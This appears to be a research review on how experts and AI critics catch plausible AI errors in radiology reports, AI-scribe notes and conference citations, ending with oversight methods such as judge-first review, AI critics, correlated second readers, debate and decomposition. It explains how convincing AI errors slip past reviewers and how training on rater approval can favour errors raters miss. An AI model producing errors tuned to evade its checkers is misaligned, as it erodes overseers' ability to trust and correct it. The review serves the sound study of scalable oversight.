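The mix of planted errors probably also makes the reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Wrong-side errors were the most common type in the planted set, but when Shen and colleagues ran an AI checker over 800 real emergency reports, only six of the 117 genuine errors it found were of that type, while 56 were omissions.

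In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 335 real errors made by radiologists. They separated interpretive errors, in which the findings and the conclusion don't match, from factual ones, such as a wrong side, word or unit. Three radiologists reviewed 300 reports, each with at least one error.

| Reviewer's experience | Interpretive errors identified | Factual errors identified |
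|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62% | 70% |
| 6 years | 58% | 49% |
| 3 years | 51% | 41% |

Wrong units stood out more than incomplete conclusions only for the most experienced reviewer. The figures are stricter than an ordinary catch rate, because reviewers got credit only if they put the error in the right category. Senior radiologists had already reviewed the hospital's reports as part of normal work, so many of the errors had presumably survived one check. If the selection argument is right, these would be the less noticeable errors of each type, which would narrow any difference between the types.

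Catch rates vary more from one experiment to another than between types of error. Gertz and colleagues (2024) used the same five types as the emergency study. They planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports, which six radiologists then read, according to RSNA. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attendings and residents 80.0%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, found that individual readers caught 33% to 69% of the factual errors planted in head CT reports.

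Reading time does not explain the difference. The fastest reader in Gertz and colleagues' experiment needed 25 seconds per report, while the fastest in the emergency study needed 109 seconds and the head CT readers took 82 to 121 seconds. The reports in Gertz and colleagues' experiment may have been shorter, or their errors easier to see. The type of an error is therefore not enough to predict how hard it is to spot. "Left" written for "right" is obvious in a report about an amputated leg but very hard to notice in a list of small lung nodules.

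### Who decides that an error is serious

A missed error matters more if it would change a patient's care, so some researchers plant only errors they consider serious. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 100 CT reports of the chest and abdomen in three versions each. Each version contained zero to seven errors, all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists took part, and two of them read each version beside the original and logged every discrepancy they considered an error.

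| Errors planted | Errors logged per read |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the researchers had planted. This only approximates a catch rate, because it compares totals instead of matching each logged error to a planted one. The task was also easier than ordinary review, since the radiologists had the correct report in front of them. They may have noticed some of the errors they didn't log but decided that the two versions meant the same thing.

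The radiologists disagreed with the researchers much more about severity. They rated only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged as significant, meaning the error would change the patient's management or follow-up. More than half of the logged errors were hallucinations, findings the original report did not contain, and the radiologists rated 71% of these as insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. An invented liver cyst, for example, may need no treatment or follow-up.

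Radiologists rated 83% of hallucinations insignificant in reports with one or two planted errors, but 65% in reports with five to seven. The model may have generated more serious hallucinations when it had to add more errors, or the radiologists may have judged each error more harshly in a report that was plainly unreliable. If the second explanation is right, radiologists judge a hallucination most leniently when it is the only error in a report.

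The radiologists' ratings are not a firm standard either. Pairs of radiologists agreed at 0.69 on how many errors the reports contained but only at 0.40 on how many were significant, on a scale where 1 means they ranked the reports identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Experts can also disagree about whether something is an error. When Sun and colleagues had two radiologists review 200 real reports that AI models had flagged, at least one radiologist confirmed the error in 163 reports, but both did so in only 99.

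These disagreements affect what a catch rate means. Suppose researchers plant 100 invented findings, and a radiologist notices 90 but lets 60 of them stand because they seem harmless. Her catch rate is 90% if the researchers count what she noticed and 30% if they count what she corrected. Both figures are correct, but someone who reads only the second might conclude that she had missed the other 70.

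The reviewer's decision to leave a harmless invention alone may be reasonable for a single patient, but it is less reasonable for the hospital, because an AI that invents a harmless cyst could invent a tumour next time. If reviewers correct only what would change a patient's care, the hospital's records will understate how often the system makes things up. An experiment can avoid much of this confusion by asking reviewers to mark every error and rate its severity separately, as Corbière and colleagues did.

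### Large and small errors in an AI's scores

The best evidence on whether experts are more likely to catch larger errors comes from outside medicine. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

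The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. After excluding doubtful cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors left. The raters disagreed with these 44% of the time, and with 10% of the scores the AI had got about right. This gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.1.

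| Distance of planted score from the original | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

The experiment mixed errors of all three sizes with sound scores, so greater suspicion can't explain the rise in the catch rate. The rise is what one would expect if plausible errors are harder to catch. The Milan mammography experiment lacked this comparison.

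But the size of an error depended partly on the case. On a five-point scale, a score can move by four points only if the AI originally gave a 1 or a 5. Those were probably the clearest cases, such as a video with no questions for the learner, where raters would find any error easier to recognise. With only 26 errors, a few unusual cases could also change the pattern.

Even so, raters who had already scored the same videos let 45% of the largest errors pass without clear disagreement. This was partly because they often disagreed with one another about what a good video was, so some may have held a view close to the planted score. A neutral response also did not count as a catch.

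The raters were not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the videos. One video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One rater said they did not know enough to judge it. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that could only be recognised with outside knowledge. This was fair to the raters, but it excluded a type of plausible error that experts in other fields have to deal with.

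None of these experiments isolates the effect of plausibility on whether experts catch an error. The radiology studies compare types of error without measuring how believable the errors are, and the teaching study changes both the size of the error and the case. An experiment could isolate the effect by changing the same detail in two ways. For example, one group of radiologists could read that a 4.9 cm aneurysm measures 5.8 cm, and another that it measures 49 cm. Both groups would have the scan, because the text alone might not reveal that 5.8 cm is wrong.

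### From noticing an error to correcting it

A reviewer who notices that something is wrong still has to find the mistake, decide it is worth correcting and know what to write instead. Errors can get through at each step. If a reviewer notices 80% of errors, locates 80% of those and corrects 80% of the ones she locates, she fixes only about half.

Knowing the right answer may be the hardest part. One note in the collection by Ben Abacha and colleagues gives the wrong immune disorder for a four-year-old boy. He had repeated bacterial infections and no detectable antibodies, and his two maternal uncles had died after similar illnesses. Doctor 2 corrected the diagnosis to a disorder that boys inherit through their mothers. Doctor 1 suggested a related disorder with a different pattern of inheritance and asked for further evaluation. The researchers marked this response incorrect, but in a clinic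 it could have led to the right test.

Proofreaders who see only the text are similarly limited when they find a contradiction. If the findings place a fracture on the left and the conclusion places it on the right, the radiologist knows that the report is wrong but has to open the image to correct it. Software that shows a draft report without the scan may therefore help a reviewer catch an error but not fix it.

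Dong and colleagues conclude that their raters often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. The raters revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. The low rate after planted errors mostly reflects the study's design, because raters scored each video before seeing the AI's score. A rater who had given a video a 4 and then saw the AI wrongly give it a 1 was right to keep the 4. The raters' reluctance to revise did leave some of their own mistakes uncorrected when the AI was right, but their average error on the scores without planted errors still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

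When a radiologist reviews an AI's draft, the same reluctance has the opposite effect. The draft becomes the report unless someone changes it, so a radiologist who has a vague doubt but does nothing has approved the error. A rating experiment in which the AI's score stood unless the expert replaced it would show how often experts correct the errors they notice.

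## Cases from practice: AI errors that passed expert review

Outside experiments, nobody plants the errors in a clinical note or a conference paper, so an auditor has to find them after the expert has finished reviewing it. Hospitals have rarely audited AI-written notes this way. Several groups have audited the references in research papers, because a computer can check whether a cited work exists.

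### How many errors a signing clinician faces

An AI scribe turns a consultation into a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 such drafts with transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the drafts, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

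At a rate of 1.47% of sentences, the average 29-sentence note contained 0.42 hallucinated sentences, 0.19 of them major. A clinician who signed 20 notes of that length a day would have about 580 sentences to read, of which eight or nine would contain a hallucination and three or four a major one. If she caught 70% of the major ones, roughly what experts managed in some of the proofreading experiments, about one a day would enter a patient's record.

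That estimate depends heavily on which version of the system she uses. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, each on 25 consultations, and one combination produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations.

| Version of the system | Major hallucinations per note | In 20 notes | Missed per day at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 versions pooled | 0.19 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
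| Revised prompt with a style guide | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Extra step that extracts facts first | 1.00 | 20 | 6 |

The 70% figure is a guess. A clinician who was in the room knows things that a proofreader doesn't, which should help her. But she is busy, and major hallucinations are rare, appearing in only about one sentence in 155. The drafts also left out 286 facts that the doctors considered major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations, and when a fact is missing there is no sentence for her to question.

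Commercial scribes make similar mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products. They used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors, then used other model runs to try to refute each candidate error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls included a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. Most notes have such a section, so only someone who remembered that the consultation was by telephone would notice the error.

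The 31.3% partly reflects how strict the checkers were. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of candidate errors that a model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of a sample of the notes contained an error. The products also had no access to patient records, which a hospital's system might supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record could have prevented, the rate falls to 24.8%.

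### What clinicians change before they sign

All these figures describe drafts. No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to count the errors left in AI-written notes after clinicians have signed them. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to a medical informatics journal, Sorin and Klang (2026) call for studies that track errors from signed notes into the referrals, medication lists and AI summaries that reuse those notes.

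The best evidence from real care comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) presents the physicians' assessments of 356 of their own drafts. They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and an error that could cause serious harm in 19 (5.3%). One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

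The pilot counted only the errors that the physicians noticed. If a physician accepted a plausible error, the note would appear in the data as sound. The physicians were also looking for errors during the pilot, and may do so less carefully in routine work.

Records of edits give an ambiguous hint of what happens then. In the Davis pilot, physicians signed 143 of 960 notes (15%) without changing a word. That could be good practice, since they found no fault with 68% of the drafts they assessed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 real encounters, found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders, symptoms and medication, and changed the wording much less often. They were evidently reading for content at least some of the time.

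Deletions are more informative, because clinicians usually have to delete words to remove an invented statement. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that across 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero, so they deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. Any false statement in those drafts stayed in the record, though the clinician may have added a correction beside it. The study doesn't show how many false statements there were.

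Checking a note against a conversation is also harder than checking a report against an X-ray, because the conversation is over. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on an Australian hospital trial in which 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations. One doctor read a long passage and couldn't remember whether the events in it had happened: "I'm just trusting what it wrote down". An error that might have been obvious to that doctor straight after the appointment had become plausible. Another doctor said that "busy doctors don't check things".

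One small study followed an unplanted error into the finished notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited the same 50 AI drafts in a simulated record system. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. A single error is weak evidence of how often physicians catch errors in general. But independent raters scored the edited notes slightly lower for correctness than the unedited drafts (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5), so editing did not make the notes more accurate overall.

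Results from older dictation software are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often nonsense, which is easy to spot. Modern scribes still occasionally make such errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A reviewer who reliably corrects that kind of error may be much worse at catching a record of an examination that never took place.

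Wang and colleagues found that 4,431 of 95,582 human-written radiology reports (4.6%) at one Chinese hospital still contained an error after a junior radiologist had drafted them and a senior one had reviewed them. The auditors read only the text, so they could not count misread images. A hospital that ran the same audit on reviewed AI drafts would learn whether its reviewers let through more or fewer errors than this.

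### Invented references in accepted papers

When asked for a reference, a language model can invent a paper and give it real researchers' names, a plausible title and a well-known journal. Anyone can expose the error by searching for the title.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found at least 100 invented references, as Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. According to Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), these references came from 53 papers, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

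Papers at other conferences also contain invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found invented references in 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 computing education conference. The chairs of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found more than 100 accepted papers that cited work that does not exist and withdrew their acceptance shortly before publication.

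People cited papers wrongly before chatbots existed, so AI is not responsible for every bad reference. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. An average of 0.89% contained an invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, a period that includes several years before ChatGPT, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because a website's citation button supplied it.

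The counts also depend on the method, as they do for clinical notes. GPTZero's figures put invented references in about 1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely ones in roughly 5% of papers from the same conference, but it also counted real papers cited with substantially wrong author lists. Automated checks can overcount too. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), software flagged 939 references as missing, but it had misread the text in 78.5% of cases, and only 5.1% were untraceable. The NeurIPS, ACL and *GhostCite* counts are more reliable because people confirmed what the software had flagged.

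### Why the reviewers missed them

The simplest explanation is that reviewers don't check references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed 30 reviewers, of whom 23 said they did not check references thoroughly and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but people are more likely to exaggerate their diligence in a survey than to understate it.

Some of the NeurIPS references support this explanation because they were obvious errors. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited "John Smith and Jane Doe". A reviewer who read the list would have noticed the first and probably the second. Both passed review, which suggests that no reviewer read those entries with any attention. A reviewer who skips the list will miss absurd references as easily as convincing ones.

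It is easier to see why reviewers skip the reference list given how long it would take them to find an invented reference. Papers in *GhostCite* had about 39 references each. If the NeurIPS papers were similar, they contained roughly 190,000 references, of which GPTZero found 100 to be invented, or one in 1,900. At 20 seconds per reference, a reviewer would need more than ten hours on average to find one, so each check is quick but has little expected benefit for the reviewer. Software could do the checking at little cost. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about four cents a paper in one scan, which would come to less than $200 for all the papers GPTZero examined.

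Plausibility may still have mattered before the papers reached a reviewer. Authors who saw "Firstname Lastname" in a draft would usually fix it, but they would have no reason to look up a reference that seemed believable. The conference's organisers suggested to Fortune (2026) that some authors had given a chatbot a partial description of a paper and asked for a formatted reference. These authors would have had a real paper in mind and might not have noticed that the chatbot had changed its details.

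A reviewer who only checked that the links worked would have missed some of the faulty references, because their link or identifier led to a real paper that did not match the details given. Ansari classed this as the main fault in four of the 100 references and as a secondary fault in another 29.

### What a collection of survivors can show

Ansari concludes that invented references get past reviewers because each one combines several kinds of deception, such as a fabricated author and a title that suits the field. All 100 references in the collection did, but Ansari, who classified them alone, gave each one both a primary and a secondary category, so the method guaranteed this result. More importantly, the collection contains only references that reviewers missed, so there is no way to tell whether the ones they caught were less convincing.

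The ACL statement doesn't give enough information to calculate how often reviewers missed non-existent references. The chairs say that reviewers had identified "many" earlier in the process, which led to rejections, but they give no number. With 100 such papers missed, the miss rate would be 20% if reviewers had caught 400 and 67% if they had caught 50. For other cases, even the number of documents checked is unknown. Ansari mentions invented references in US government reports and in consultancy work that led to a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars, but not how many sound reports the same people had checked.

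Errors that pass review will tend to look plausible even if plausibility makes little difference to any one reviewer. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors, 800 plausible and 200 obvious, and five people read each document in turn.

| Stage | Plausible errors | Obvious errors | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the documents | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After five readers who each catch 30% of both kinds | 134 | 34 | 80% |
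| After five readers who each catch 30% of plausible and 40% of obvious errors | 134 | 16 | 90% |

In the second row, plausibility has no effect on the readers, yet four-fifths of the surviving errors are plausible because the AI mostly makes errors of that kind. In the third row, each reader misses 70% of plausible errors and 60% of obvious ones. Under the selection model, with no training involved, this difference compounds over five readers and raises the plausible share of survivors to nine-tenths. Someone who saw only the 150 survivors might wrongly conclude that experts are nearly helpless against plausible errors and almost never miss obvious ones.

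Later discovery filters the collection again, in the opposite direction, because an error enters it only if somebody eventually notices. The most convincing errors may never be noticed. The software behind *GhostCite* accepts any reference whose title closely matches a real one, so it misses invented references whose titles differ from a real one by a word or so. In medicine, an invented normal finding might be discovered only if the patient later fell ill. Published cases could therefore make surviving errors look either more or less plausible than they are.

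Conferences could avoid both problems by scanning papers when they arrive. GPTZero found 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR, another AI conference, and Fortune reports that the organisers have since hired the company to check submissions. The organisers could rate how believable each invented reference is, withhold the results until the reviews are in, and then record which ones the reviewers mentioned. This would give them catch rates for plausible and obvious errors that nobody had planted.

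## Experiments on better review, and what they mean for scalable oversight

Software can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but most plausible errors in medicine can't be checked this way. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the review itself by changing when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, adding AI critics and second readers, breaking hard judgements into easier ones, and having computers do some of the checking. Several of these methods raise the overall share of errors caught, but they differ greatly in how well they catch errors that look right.

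### Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer

A physician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has her own judgment to compare with it. The evidence is mixed on how much this helps. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, and they call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first, although their groups were tiny. In the Milan mammography experiment, which AuntMinnieEurope covered, committing to a score first made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed a wrong AI score.

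*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested whether it matters if people first answer before or after seeing an AI's advice, using errors that experts had already rated for believability. The participants were 240 trainee teachers in China. Two groups read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each, with advice they knew came from an AI. One of these groups answered, saw the advice and answered again, while the other saw the advice from the start. A third group worked without AI.

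Half of the advice was wrong. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the wrong advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. Seven experts rated the wrong advice an average of 4.3 out of 5 for surface plausibility, after Yan had rewritten any they found unconvincing.

| Advice | Outcome | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
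| Wrong | Chose the right plan and rationale | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Wrong | Copied the AI's plan and rationale | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right | Chose the right plan and rationale | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing it did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. This is good evidence that judging first can protect people from plausible errors, at least while they are still learning their profession.

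Whether judging first helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. On the raw figures, it would help unless the AI were right more than about 94% of the time. After adjustment for baseline skill, trainees who judged first did about four or five points worse when the advice was right, which would lower the break-even point to about 78%. The experiment was too small to show whether judging first does any harm when the advice is right. A good medical AI may be right more than 78% of the time, so judging first could help or hurt overall in a clinic.

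The trainees also abandoned their right answers less often after seeing wrong advice, roughly 16% of the time compared with an estimated 39% for the Milan radiologists. Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists were the ones with professional experience. The radiologists may have given way more often because the wrong score was only one category from their own, so accepting it was a small change. If so, judging first protects reviewers least against the errors closest to their own answers, which are probably also the most believable.

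Showing AI advice only when it contradicts the reviewer's first decision cannot help when the reviewer has already made the AI's mistake. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested such a system. When the AI was wrong, it contradicted the user in about 74% of cases, and users kept their correct decision in 84% of those. So out of 100 wrong AI answers, users rejected about 62 and switched to about 12. In the other 26, the user had made the same mistake and saw no warning. Shared mistakes therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the AI errors that got through.

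Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders without planting any errors. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's answer either before or after giving their own. The average diagnostic score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so deferring to it usually helped.

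The trial also exposed a flaw in the judge-first procedure. Physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the chatbot's supposedly independent list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's. When the AI had gone first, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The procedure had shielded the physicians from the AI's mistakes, but the AI could be influenced by theirs. A hospital could avoid this by sending the AI only the case.

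Judging first is also much easier with a diagnosis than with a document. A clinician can commit to a BI-RADS (breast imaging) category in seconds, but to judge first with an AI scribe, she would have to write the note herself.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads another system's work and points out possible mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers trained a model on these examples to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

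OpenAI wanted such critics to help the people who rate outputs during training. Raters who catch more errors reward fewer of them, so training should select less strongly for plausible errors. Some selection would remain, because the model could still be rewarded for errors that both the raters and the critic missed.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested newer systems on ten psychology papers in which he had planted 100 errors, working with Anthropic's Claude. The models found his first, cruder errors so easily that he replaced them with subtler ones, often made by deleting a sentence that readers needed. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Litvak also cites a group at the University of Chicago whose best system found 71.6% of the errors planted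 in papers from eight subject areas.

The change from the first set to the final one suggests that AI critics, like people, have more trouble with subtle errors. But Litvak revised the errors until they were hard for models, so 71% is not an estimate of what a critic would catch in ordinary papers. No human experts reviewed the same papers. An AI judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only a sample of its judgments.

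The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

Omissions are much easier to catch when the text contains evidence of them. Wang and colleagues found that a language model, Qwen3, detected 96% of omissions in real radiology reports. These were mismatches within a report, such as a nodule that appeared in the findings but not in the conclusion. Litvak's deletions left no such mismatch, so a critic had to know what a careful author would have included. A critic that reads only the text of a radiology report faces the same difficulty if it never mentions a tumour visible on the scan.

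The critic, Qwen3, did far better than people on errors within the text. Of the 335 real errors that three radiologists also reviewed, it identified and correctly categorized 96%, while the radiologists managed 45% to 67%. Qwen3 took about six seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists. The hospital's own review had missed these errors.

False alarms can cancel out this benefit when errors are rare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report Error Detection*, ran AI proofreaders on 1,000 ordinary reports without planting any errors. With a single prompt, the AI flagged 192 reports, of which only 12 contained a real error. The researchers then split the work into three steps: one model extracted the relevant text, a second listed possible errors, and a third pass tried to rule them out.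 This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly. Human review of those 88 reports, at $3 each, made up $264 of the total cost of about $270.

Newer critics may do better. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 90% of the reports that Qwen3 flagged contained an error. Errors were about three times as common in that study as confirmed errors were in the study by Kim and colleagues. This explains only part of the gap, because nearly three-quarters of Qwen3's alerts would still have been right at the lower error rate.

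Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the comments that didn't identify a planted error may have pointed out real flaws in the original papers. A reviewer has to decide which comments to believe, which is hardest when the error is subtle, because a correct comment can look like nitpicking.

### Second readers who fail on different cases

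Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of an AI's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they always fail on the same cases, the second reviewer adds nothing and both miss 30%. In general, if m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

- share of errors that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%.

Plausible errors can create this correlation even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose 75 of 100 errors are obvious and 25 are plausible, and each reviewer misses 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the plausible ones.

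| Type of error | Number | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 75 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Plausible | 25 | 22.5 | 20.25 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 21 |

Each reviewer misses 30% of the errors. Together they miss 21%, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer catches nine-tenths of the obvious errors that the first one missed, but only a tenth of the plausible ones. So adding a reviewer with the same blind spots does little about plausible errors, even if both work carefully.

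*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how much a language model's errors overlap with their clinicians' errors before adopting it. The clinician and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would count how often one, both or neither was wrong. Two models could each be 90% accurate even if one fails on the same cases as clinicians and the other gets those cases right.

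In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75, including 15 in which both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases, roughly half as many. The model would still be useful, because it would be right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. Shared errors are so rare that a hospital would struggle to apply such a rule. The researchers calculate that a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

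The audit also counts some errors that the hospital would probably notice. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the clinician diagnoses pneumonia and the model diagnoses heart failure. Both are wrong, but Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician because the two diagnoses disagree. It is more dangerous if both diagnose pneumonia. A hospital concerned about plausible errors could count these matching mistakes separately.

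Evidence suggests that people and AI models have partly different blind spots. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from language models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. A person may therefore be a better second reader for an AI than another AI would be. But Amoei and colleagues also cite mammography research in which lesions that radiologists struggled to diagnose were hard for AI too.

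Litvak's results show how much AI systems can overlap in the errors they miss. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, whereas combining different systems raised the total found from 71 to 93 out of 100. All 11 systems in his ranking missed the remaining seven. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been about one in 6,500.

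Programs with different designs can still fail together. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently developed versions of a computer program. Across a million tests each, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained that this could happen because some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs fail on them.

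Disagreement between readers also creates work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection held steady, but the number of cases that needed arbitration rose by 38%. In the study's own comparison, using AI as the first reader lowered final accuracy from 85.0% to 80.8%. The second radiologists were better at overturning the AI's mistakes than a human colleague's, but they could not make up for the extra false alarms.

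### Debate and decomposition

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each AI has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. Suppose one AI argues that a lung nodule is harmless because it hasn't grown in two years. The other replies that the nodule was 4 mm on the earlier scan and is 6 mm now. The judge can settle the point by checking the two measurements instead of assessing the whole case.

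Debate has helped human judges answer questions when they lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments.

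Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on approval training, which used questions from the same collection, a more persuasive model misled people more often. Having two opposing debaters may explain the difference, because the one arguing for the truth also becomes more persuasive. But the debate experiment also used software to verify quotations, which may have contributed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, invented evidence was one of the main ways that wrong answers got through.

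Less interactive versions of debate have been disappointing. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one argument for each side of a reading question and found no improvement in accuracy. Similarly, in the earlier test, ChatGPT's two-sided explanations did no better than showing people the source passages. Debate may also help less when the judge has the evidence but lacks the skill to interpret it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found clear gains over answering directly when only the debaters could see the text, but mixed results on other tasks. Those gains may not carry over to a radiologist reviewing an AI's report, who already has the scan.

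Neither debater can expose an error that both overlook. If they are copies of the same model, they may share the assumption that led to the error.

Decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer, then combines the answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people a model's two most likely answers, on 122 questions where the model was unsure. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy when the model was right but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong. People who answered only subtasks, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this gap. A reviewer can't defer to an answer she hasn't seen, so decomposition can protect against a persuasive conclusion much as judging before seeing the model's answer does.

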